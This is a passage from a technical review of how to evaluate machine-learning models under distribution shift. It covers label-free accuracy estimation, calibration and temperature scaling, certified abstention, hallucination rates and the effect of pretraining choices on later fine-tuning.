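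Later researchers found cases where the relation reverses, and models that score better on the original data do worse on the new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. If some X-rays in the training data have the wrong diagnosis, a model can fit them only by using details unrelated to the disease. Relying on those details may do little harm until they change at a new hospital.

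A good average can also conceal a reversal within the new data. Suppose model A is 95% accurate at the old hospital and model B is 90% accurate. At the new one:

| | Share of new patients | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40% | 95% | 70% |
| Group 2 | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| All patients | 100% | 83% | 79% |

Model A has the better average at both hospitals, but it is worse for most of the new patients. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a method to search for such groups in standard benchmarks. The groups sometimes made up more than half of the new data. In wildlife camera photographs, the researchers connect the hidden failures with reliance on daylight. According to MIT EECS's article about the work, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning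 metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another.

The choice of benchmarks may also have made the line look more general than it is. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular test sets leave out the changes that would make a shortcut harmful. If a skin cancer model relies on surgeons' ink marks, a new test set with the same ink marks won't reveal that reliance.

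### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Even where the line holds, finding its slope and intercept directly requires labels from the new environment. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate them without any. Two models agree on an input if they give the same answer, whether or not that answer is right, so measuring agreement needs no labels. The method works as follows:

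1. Collect several neural networks for the same task, some labelled old cases and some unlabelled new ones. Copies saved at different points in a single training run can also serve.
2. For each pair of networks, calculate how often they agree on the old cases and how often on the new ones.
3. Rescale both figures with the probit function, plot one point per pair and fit a line. This gives estimates $\hat a$ and $\hat b$.
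4. Check that the points lie close to the line. If they don't, the estimate is unreliable.
5. Put each network's old accuracy into the fitted line:

$$\widehat{\text{Acc}}_{\text{new}}=\Phi\big(\hat a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{old}})+\hat b\big).$$

For a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the lines that Baek and colleagues fitted give these results:

| New photographs | Estimate from agreement, no labels | Estimate from the true accuracy line |
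|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 87.6% | 83.5% |

The first estimate is good enough for many purposes. The second is 4 points too high, although the data points fitted both lines almost perfectly. A refined version of the method also uses each network's agreement with the others on the new data. Its average error was about 2 points or less on seven of the eight test sets where the linear relationship held, and about 5 points on the two where it didn't. One of the two was Camelyon17, where $R^2$ for agreement was only 0.23, so a user would have seen the problem at step 4.

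No one has fully explained why the two lines match. Baek and colleagues found that the slopes and intercepts differed for random forests, nearest-neighbour methods and other older techniques, so the match isn't a general property of classifiers.

Agreement is misleading when models make the same mistakes. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that agreement was higher than accuracy when the data contained a shortcut, so an accuracy estimate based on agreement would be too high. Like any method that uses only unlabelled new data, agreement can't detect concept shift.

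### How label-free methods compare

Other methods use a model's confidence to estimate its accuracy in the new environment. In average thresholded confidence (ATC), developers choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. If a model is 92% accurate at the old hospital, they choose the threshold that 92% of old cases exceed. If only 80% of cases at the new hospital exceed it, they predict 80% accuracy there. This works only if confidence relates to accuracy in the same way in both environments.

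*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label-free methods using 1,444 models and 29 test datasets. For each dataset, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between predicted and true performance, which is 1 if a method puts the models in the right order and −1 if it reverses the order. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if this correlation was above 0.7. The Agreement method was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, the most of any method, and ATC was effective on 19.

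| New data | Agreement | ATC | Effective methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially damaged photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 9 |
| Satellite images from other times and regions (FMoW) | 0.86 | 0.96 | 4 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | −0.64 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women (CheXpert) | −0.53 | 0.05 | 1 |

Most methods did well on artificial damage, which earlier studies had often used to evaluate them. They did much worse on the two medical datasets. There, choosing a model by agreement would tend to pick one of the worst models. Yu and colleagues suspect that shortcuts cause overconfidence. In a set of celebrity portraits, for example, most blond people in the training data were women, and models confidently classified blond men as not blond.

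A hospital with only one model can't measure agreement between models, but it can use a method that needs only one. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses old labelled cases to learn which patterns in a model's raw scores go with right answers. On one set of product reviews, its accuracy estimates were off by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with 5.9 for ATC. On artificially damaged photographs from 100 categories, they were off by 6.6 points or more, compared with 3.9 for ATC. A method's record on one kind of shift is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on another.

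Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, use no data from the new environment at all. They collect pairs of X-rays taken of the same patient at different times, and random pairs from different patients. They then compare how much a model's output changes within each kind of pair:

$$\text{STAMP}=1-\frac{\text{average squared change, same patient}}{\text{average squared change, different patients}}.$$

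A score near 1 means the output depends mostly on the patient and little on incidental details such as positioning. Mahbub and Biswas computed this score for 44 chest X-ray models and compared the rankings with AUC on four outside datasets.

| Basis for ranking the models | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.320 |
| ATC | 0.380 |
| STAMP | 0.715 |
| AUC on labelled old data | 0.727 |

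STAMP beat both methods that use new images, but the ordinary old test score did slightly better than STAMP. Developers nearly always have the old labels needed to compute that score, so STAMP is most useful here as a supplement. On three of the datasets, it partly predicted which models would do better or worse than expected from their old scores. On the fourth, which covers only pneumonia, STAMP's rank correlation was 0.311 and the old score's was 0.291.

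### Choosing among models with nearly equal scores

The score on the old data was the best guide for those chest X-ray models but a poor one for the blood-cell models. This is probably because all 15 blood-cell models scored between 0.98 and 0.997, so their ranking depended on tiny differences.

Sharma and Tapadiva measured each choice of model by its regret, which is the best available model's new score minus the chosen model's new score. With equal numbers of each cell type, choosing by the old score gave an average regret of 0.235, and choosing by agreement gave 0.051. Another label-free score, marginal entropy, appeared to be perfect, with a regret of 0.

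Marginal entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its answers over the possible cell types. It helps find models that give almost every cell the same answer. But blood contains far more neutrophils than basophils, so a correct model's answers should be uneven. If a sample is 60% neutrophils, 30% lymphocytes, 6% monocytes, 3% eosinophils and 1% basophils, a model that classifies every cell correctly has a marginal entropy of about 1.4 bits. A model that wrongly gives each answer equally often has about 2.3 bits, so it ranks higher on this measure.

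On MLL23, the choice by marginal entropy became worse than the choice by old score as soon as the proportions were unequal:

| Cell types in the new data | Regret, marginal entropy | Regret, old score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 0.002 | 0.162 |
| Similar to ordinary blood | 0.290 | 0.151 |
| Mostly neutrophils | 0.372 | 0.139 |
| Few lymphocytes | 0.252 | 0.122 |

Sharma and Tapadiva did not test agreement with unequal proportions, so its regret of 0.051 may not hold in a working laboratory. Developers who want to use a label-free score should first try it on old labelled data, resampled to the proportions they expect in the new environment. They still need some new labels to make the final choice between a few good candidates.

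### More than one new test set

A model that does well on one out-of-distribution test may do poorly on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained the models on small samples from one dataset and tested them on seven others. The largest OPT model scored 96.1% on the dataset it was trained on, 86.0% on one of the new datasets, and 49.7% on another, which is about what guessing would give.

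They also asked whether a model that does unusually well on one new test set tends to do unusually well on others. Simple correlations can't answer this, because a generally better model improves on all of them at once. Boglioni and colleagues therefore tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning and predicted its score on each new test set $d$ from its score on the old one. The residual at checkpoint $t$ is the part that the old score doesn't explain:

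$$e_t^{d}=s_t^{d}-f^{d}(s_t^{\text{old}}).$$

The partial correlation between two test sets is the correlation between their residuals. Some of these correlations were strongly positive and others were negative, and the same two test sets could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. If general robustness were a single property, the correlations should have been mostly positive. Larger models did not have consistently stronger correlations.

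The study covers a single task, and its models have at most 32 billion weights, so the pattern may differ in today's largest models. Still, it gives developers little reason to treat one good out-of-distribution result as evidence of general robustness. If a hospital plans to use a model with two new scanners and in a children's ward, it should test the model under all three conditions.

### Repeated tries and small variations

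General-purpose language models are also harder to test because they usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Asking each question once measures the model's average accuracy, but someone who automates a task needs to know what share of questions it will answer correctly on every try.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the difference on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, in which the names, order or layout vary but the task stays the same. Kelly and colleagues put each question to each model six times. If $c$ of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

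$$\text{pass}^4=\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}.$$

A model that answers a question correctly in five of six tries has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but its pass⁴ is only $5/15=33\%$. Kelly and colleagues multiply the pass⁴ values of the four question variants to get the family score, which estimates how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all repeats and variants |
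|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but more than 29 points behind on the stricter measure. Part of this gap comes from refusals, which count as failures. Without them, Opus would score 67.4%.

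About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Repeating a question reveals only the inconsistent failures, and variants help to find the consistent ones. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. A developer who tested only one of those three variants would probably have missed the problem.

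The absolute numbers probably overstate how often these models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Developers can easily apply the method to a new environment by taking real cases from it, writing a few variants of each and running every variant several times.

Tests should also use the same settings as actual use. With less reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on all repeats and variants fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. Almost all of the loss came from text and symbolic tasks rather than vision, so a company that lowers the effort to save money could lose reliability on invoices while its results on photographs hardly change.

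## Checking whether the model's confidence can still be trusted

A model that makes more mistakes in a new environment may still be useful if its confidence is low when it is wrong. Suppose a pneumonia model misreads 200 of 1,000 X-rays at a new hospital, where radiologists have time to check 400 of the X-rays. If 180 of the mistakes are among the 400 X-rays with the lowest confidence, the radiologists can correct those 180, and only 20 mistakes remain. If the model is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, the same amount of checking finds about 80 mistakes and leaves 120. Accuracy is 80% in both cases, so measuring it can't distinguish them.

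### Calibration

A classifier usually gives each possible answer a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of all the X-rays on which it is 80% confident, it should classify 80% correctly.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Developers sort labelled cases into $B$ bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps:

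$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. With 1,000 X-rays and three bins, the calculation might look like this:

| Confidence | X-rays | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
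| 90–100% | 500 | 96% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| All | 1,000 | 84% | 72% | | ECE = 0.12 |

This model is overconfident in every bin, and its overconfidence is greatest in the highest-confidence bin. ECE alone doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so developers should also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is +0.12 here.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not make a model useful. At a clinic where 10% of patients have pneumonia, a program that calls every patient healthy with 90% confidence has an ECE of 0. ECE is also noisy in small samples. In a bin of 20 cases with a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy will differ from the true accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average, by chance alone.

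Developers of language models often use perplexity, a single score that combines confidence with correctness. It measures how surprising the right answers are to the model, so lower is better. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, show how it can favour the less accurate of two models. If a model chooses between two answers with constant confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, the logarithm of its perplexity is

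$$-a\log c-(1-a)\log(1-c).$$

Choosing a model by perplexity, where lower is better, can mean picking the less accurate one. A model that is right 95% of the time but only 60% confident has a log perplexity of 0.53, while a model that is right 85% of the time and 85% confident has a log perplexity of 0.42. In experiments, distribution shift was a key cause of such bad choices. Developers should therefore report accuracy and calibration separately.

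### Good calibration on old data is weak evidence

Calibration in the old environment may not carry over to the new one. In an early large comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested several ways of estimating confidence on images, text and advertising data, including photographs with 80 combinations of type and strength of artificial damage. As the damage increased, accuracy and calibration both got worse, even for models that were well calibrated on undamaged photographs. Most methods also produced high confidence on images from outside the training categories.

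Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar problem in models for satellite and aerial images. They examined 152 papers that introduced such models, and none reported a calibration measure. They also tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight were trained on Earth-observation images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. They kept each encoder's weights fixed and trained a simple classifier on top for each of four datasets. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images, at five levels of severity.

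On clean images the two groups of trained encoders were almost equal in accuracy and calibration. At the middle level of severity, their ECE differed widely:

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | ECE, cloud | ECE, sensor noise | ECE, motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraMind (Earth observation) | 0.869 | 0.027 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Panopticon (Earth observation) | 0.881 | 0.023 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
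| ViT-L/16 (photographs) | 0.870 | 0.020 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Swin-Tiny (photographs) | 0.835 | 0.064 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Average, Earth observation | 0.847 | 0.034 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Average, photographs | 0.839 | 0.038 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

Swin-Tiny had the worst calibration of all 16 encoders on clean images and the best under cloud. The rank correlation between expected calibration error on clean images and under cloud was only 0.07. For accuracy, the correlation with the clean ranking was somewhat higher under cloud, at 0.39, but only 0.05 under sensor noise. These figures are imprecise with only 16 encoders, but the rankings became less stable with all three kinds of damage.

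Nearly all the calibration errors were due to overconfidence. At every severity of every kind of damage, the encoders trained on Earth-observation images had a higher average ECE than those trained on photographs. This is surprising, since a developer might expect specialised training to help with cloudy satellite images.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the classifier on top of the Earth-observation encoders may have received too little sign of image damage to lower its confidence. When the images were damaged, these encoders' outputs changed less but lost just as much useful information. This evidence is only correlational, and Panopticon is an exception, because its outputs also changed little but it made the fewest confident errors. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe. Training on photographs often includes deliberately blurred images, which may explain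 part of the gap.

Calibration also got worse when labelled data were scarce. When the researchers trained the classifiers on 1% of the data instead of 75%, the accuracy rankings stayed fairly stable (a correlation of 0.75), but the calibration rankings did not (0.28). Developers who adapt a model with a few hundred new labels should therefore measure its calibration again.

### Temperature scaling

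The most common correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities with one number. A neural network gives each answer $k$ a score $s_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a temperature $T$ first:

$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers confidence. If two answers have scores of 3 and 0, the model's confidence in the first is 95% at $T=1$ and 82% at $T=2$. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the right answers the highest probability on labelled cases kept out of training. The answer with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Temperature scaling needs no estimate of how common each answer is, unlike prior correction, which adjusts for changes in those frequencies.

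The correction often fails when the labelled cases come only from the old environment. Lehmann and colleagues fitted $T$ on 400 clean images per dataset. Under moderate cloud, this correction barely changed the average ECE of the Earth-observation encoders, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. The clouds had reduced average accuracy across all 16 encoders from 84% to 34%, and a temperature that suits 84% accuracy is far too low for 34%.

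Other methods helped in some conditions. Ovadia and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of several separately trained models gave better calibration under strong shift, and that five models provided most of the benefit. In the satellite study, averaging five classifiers on the same encoder helped only partly. A classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

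Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had more success with temperature scaling in *SHIFT-JEV*. They studied language models that give each option in a numbered list a probability and choose one, for example to identify what a bank customer wants. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3 on four tasks and fitted $T$ on held-out examples from the same tasks. They then tested the models in nine environments with shifts such as new subjects, changed frequencies of the right answers, and reworded or reordered options.

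| Average ECE under shift | Small model (0.6 billion weights) | Larger model (4 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.289 | 0.182 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| After fine-tuning and temperature scaling | 0.087 | 0.078 |

Even after both steps, ECE was 0.08 to 0.17 on new subjects, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 on familiar tasks. The shifts were milder than the cloud cover in the satellite study, which may be why temperature scaling helped more. The small model's accuracy was 79% on familiar tasks and averaged 64% under shift.

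Calibration sometimes improved with little gain in accuracy. On a set of banking requests with 77 possible intents, the changes raised the small model's accuracy only from 18% to 19%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.47 to 0.11. The model was still wrong about four times in five, but software could now use its low confidence to pass the requests to a person.

### Abstention

A system with an abstention rule answers only when its confidence or some other score passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. A stricter threshold usually lowers both.

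In the three-bin example above, the model is wrong on 28% of X-rays overall. If it answers only when its confidence is above 70%, it covers 80% of X-rays and is wrong on about 24% of those. With a 90% threshold, it covers 50% and is wrong on 20% of those. If the hospital can accept an error rate of at most 10%, neither threshold is strict enough.

A certified abstention rule is a way to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Saeed and colleagues use a method called Learn-then-Test:

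1. The developers set a target, such as an error rate of at most 10% among answered cases, and a confidence level for the guarantee, such as 90%.
2. They use half of their labelled calibration cases to propose thresholds.
3. On the other half, they start with the strictest threshold and calculate an upper limit for its true error rate. With 200 answered cases, up to 14 mistakes would pass and 15 would fail.
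4. They continue to more permissive thresholds until one fails, and keep the last one that passed. If none passes, the system answers nothing.

With at least 90% probability, the chosen threshold has a true error rate of at most 10%. This guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the cases in use are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. A distribution shift breaks this assumption, so if all the calibration cases come from the old hospital, the guarantee does not cover the new one.

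To see how often certified thresholds failed under shift, Saeed and colleagues trained three copies of each model with different random seeds and tested each copy in the nine shifted environments. This gave 27 tests per model size, each with a target error rate of 10%.

| Rule for answering | Small model: coverage | Small model: tests over target | Larger model: coverage | Larger model: tests over target |
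|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified threshold on highest probability | 43% | 15 of 27 | 56% | 5 of 27 |
| Certified threshold on a learned risk score | 38% | 5 of 27 | 56% | 3 of 27 |
| Conformal prediction sets | 54% | 14 of 27 | 74% | 9 of 27 |

The learned risk score predicts mistakes from several signals, including the number of options and the margin between the two most likely ones. Conformal prediction sets are lists of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, and the system answers only when the list has a single entry. That rate is guaranteed across all the lists, but not among the cases the system answers, so the method's poor result here is unsurprising. The 27 tests are not independent because they share many questions.

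Using the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on familiar tasks and the other on two shifted datasets, gave the fewest failures, with 3 of 27 for the small model and 2 of 27 for the larger one. This rule was found only after the results were known, so it needs a fresh test.

A rule can also meet its target by answering almost nothing. With a 5% target and thresholds certified only on familiar tasks, the main SHIFT-JEV system answered none of the shifted questions with the small model and 1.4% with the larger one. It had no failures, but it was useless. Developers should therefore report coverage, the share of questions answered, along with the error rate.

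Abstaining when confidence is low doesn't make a model reliable if its most confident answers are also wrong. On the banking requests and a set of financial news messages, the small model was wrong 30% to 60% of the time even among the 5% of answers it was most confident in. In the satellite study, declining the least confident 10% of images improved accuracy less and less as the damage grew, and under the heaviest damage it sometimes slightly lowered accuracy.

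Another difficult case is an input for which no available answer is right, such as an X-ray of a disease not on the model's list. Saeed and colleagues simulated this by deleting the right option from each question. The three copies of the larger model's system declined 72%, 14% and 38% of these questions and got the rest wrong.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that a model should abstain when its internal representation of an image is far from those of the training images. But in the SHIFT-JEV experiments, a score based only on this kind of distance predicted mistakes barely better than chance. Distance can show that an input is unfamiliar, but the model may still answer it correctly.

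### Guessing on factual questions

Current general-purpose models differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" leaves out the questions that a model answers correctly:

$$\text{rate}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{questions declined}}$$

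If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 18 wrong and declines 12, its rate of wrong answers among the 30 questions it didn't get right is $18/30=60\%$, although only 18% of all its responses are wrong.

| Model and reasoning effort | Rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
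| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | October 2026 |

The November figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the October figures from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Results also depend on a model's settings. The company's leaderboard, *All evaluations*, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% with medium effort and 11% with high effort.

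A model that rarely guesses may still know less than one that guesses often, so buyers should look at accuracy as well. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed often, but only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate on the same test.

These rates measure guessing on factual questions, not behaviour under distribution shift. A model that declines to answer obscure history questions may still invent an invoice number when a scan is unreadable. A company that plans to use a model on invoices should include some unreadable scans in its test and count how often the model declines to answer.

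## Choosing a base model that can still be modified

If the unmodified model isn't good enough in the new environment, developers usually have to fine-tune a model, and they often have several base models to choose from. Two base models with equal test scores can differ in how much they learn from the same fine-tuning and in how many of their earlier abilities they keep. A team should therefore try the fine-tuning on a small scale before it commits to a base model, rather than choose by test score alone.

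Most of the evidence comes from language models. Their developers first pretrain them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, then fine-tune them to follow instructions. Few organisations can afford pretraining, so most teams adopt a base model whose pretraining they can't change.

### More pretraining, worse results

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a case where more pretraining gave a worse starting point for fine-tuning, contrary to what developers have generally assumed. They used OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights, because its developers had published checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in pretraining. They fine-tuned these checkpoints on the same instruction-following data, choosing for each one the learning rate (how far each training step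 moves the weights) that gave the best result on the new task.

Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints with more pretraining performed better. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one trained on 2.3 trillion on an instruction-following test, and about 2% lower on several reasoning and general-knowledge benchmarks. It scored roughly the same as a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so on these tests the second half of its pretraining brought no benefit that remained after fine-tuning.

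The result depended on the task. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, more pretraining continued to improve the score on the new task but also increased the damage to older abilities. On a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, the extra damage outweighed the gains from the extra pretraining.

### Progressive sensitivity

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of their own, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Instead of fine-tuning them at first, they added random noise to the weights:

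$$\tilde\theta=\theta+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\gamma^2\Sigma)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\gamma$ sets the amount of noise, and $\Sigma$ scales the noise to the weights' spread before training. Springer and colleagues then measured perplexity (lower is better) on ordinary web text. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pretraining, an effect they call progressive sensitivity.

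The final result depends on two opposing trends, as these invented numbers show:

| Amount of pretraining | Perplexity before noise | Increase from noise | Perplexity after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 30 | 1 | 31 |
| 2 units | 27 | 2 | 29 |
| 4 units | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| 8 units | 24 | 9 | 33 |

At first the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, but later its sensitivity grows faster, so the values in the last column fall and then rise. With more noise, the lowest value occurs after less pretraining.

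Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. A lower learning rate reduces the damage because it moves the weights less, but the model may learn too little of the new task. When Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each small model, the decline disappeared for some tasks and remained for others.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, connect this sensitivity with the curvature of the loss, the average error that training minimises. Late in pretraining, the loss is nearly flat at the model's current weights, so a small move raises it mainly through its curvature. If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$, the loss on the old data rises by about

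$$\tfrac12\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature in the direction of the move. Moving twice as far does about four times the damage. In models with 60 million weights, this curvature increased as pretraining went on. The formula usually overestimated the damage, especially for large moves, so it's more useful as an explanation than as a forecast.

### How general the effect is

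Springer and colleagues found no such decline in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. In larger models, the decline might appear only after more pretraining, or not at all.

Their result for the 1-billion-weight model also has a confounder. Developers normally lower the learning rate during pretraining, so the 3-trillion-token checkpoint had both more training and a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues removed this difference only in their small models, by reducing the learning rate to zero in every run.

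The learning rate seems to matter. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, examined two models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then cut it. The models' sensitivity to noise stayed flat during the constant phase and rose sharply after the cut. In SmolLM3-3B, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. This evidence is correlational, and most of the models in the study have only 1 to 3 billion weights. The number of tokens may also matter, since sensitivity rose with token count in Springer and colleagues' small models even though every run ended at the same learning rate.

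Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, either lowering the learning rate in one of several standard ways or holding it constant after a brief warm-up. The constant-rate models averaged 1.7 and 0.8 points below the best of the others before fine-tuning, but were 0.3 and 1.1 points ahead afterward. These differences are small, but the reversal appeared at both sizes, and again when the researchers added an intermediate stage of training.

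Watts and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Springer paper, compared two base models with nearly equal benchmark scores. They continued the pretraining of one OLMo model with 1 billion weights in two ways, using either the standard recipe or sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. The two versions averaged 43.2 and 42.9 respectively on general benchmarks. The researchers then fine-tuned both until they had learned the new task about equally well. The sharpness-aware version lost 31% less benchmark performance than the standard one after training on one set of mathematics problems, 22% less on another, and 35% less after instruction tuning. It had no such advantage after training on texts about music.

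Less is known about image models, which may behave differently. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining made later fine-tuning more stable in small vision models but could make it less stable in language models.

A team choosing among finished models can't use these pretraining methods. But if a model's developers have published intermediate checkpoints, the team can also consider an earlier one.

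### Weight decay and plasticity

Base models also differ in plasticity, or how well they learn the new task. One influence on it is weight decay, a pretraining setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\gamma\lambda\theta$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which developers commonly set to 0.1. With that value and a learning rate of 0.0004, each step shrinks the weights by 0.004%.

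In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay. The models came from two families, Llama-2 and OLMo-2, and had 0.5 to 4 billion weights. The researchers pretrained most of them on 20 tokens per weight and one group on 140. They then fine-tuned the models on six reasoning datasets, five datasets of language understanding and common sense, and one safety dataset.

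Models trained with a weight decay above 0.1 generally learned the new tasks better, up to a point. For reasoning, the best value was 1.0 in all the groups with 20 tokens per weight and 0.3 in the group with 140. In four of the five groups, this was higher than the value that gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning. The two values were equal in the fifth group, but the researchers tried only three values there.

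The group with 140 tokens per weight shows most clearly why the best pretrained model can be the wrong choice:

| Weight decay | Loss before fine-tuning (lower is better) | General accuracy before fine-tuning | Reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.609 | 61% | Worst of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.621 | 60% | Best of the three |
| 1.0 | 2.706 | 56% | Better than with 0.1 |

The advantage of higher weight decay persisted when Han and colleagues varied the learning rate in pretraining, and when they varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay in fine-tuning. They changed weight decay while holding the other settings fixed, which is strong evidence that it causes the improvement. The reason is less certain. Higher weight decay made it easier for a simple classifier to read information such as a text's topic from the model's internal representations. This may help fine-tuning,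 but the evidence for that is only correlational.

Models with higher plasticity sometimes lost more of their earlier abilities, so a buyer who needs the model to keep its general knowledge might prefer the version with a weight decay of 0.1. Han and colleagues did not test the largest models, and the results may not carry over to them. They suggest that a much lower pretraining loss may matter more than plasticity at that scale.

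### Losing the ability to learn

As training continues, a model can also become less able to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, which affects abilities the model already has. Researchers first noticed loss of plasticity more than two decades ago. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues showed in experiments with image tasks that it tends to appear after long training on changing data, and sooner in smaller networks.

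Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) asked in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* whether larger models avoid plasticity loss. They trained language models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million weights (not counting the tables that represent individual tokens). The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly its errors fell. They discarded the copy afterward so that the original never learned Vietnamese.

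At every size, the model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest models began to decline straight after the first cycle, and one with 83 million weights began after the seventh. Larger models improved for longer first, because what they had learned from other languages helped with Vietnamese. The researchers fitted a curve to the point where the decline began:

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

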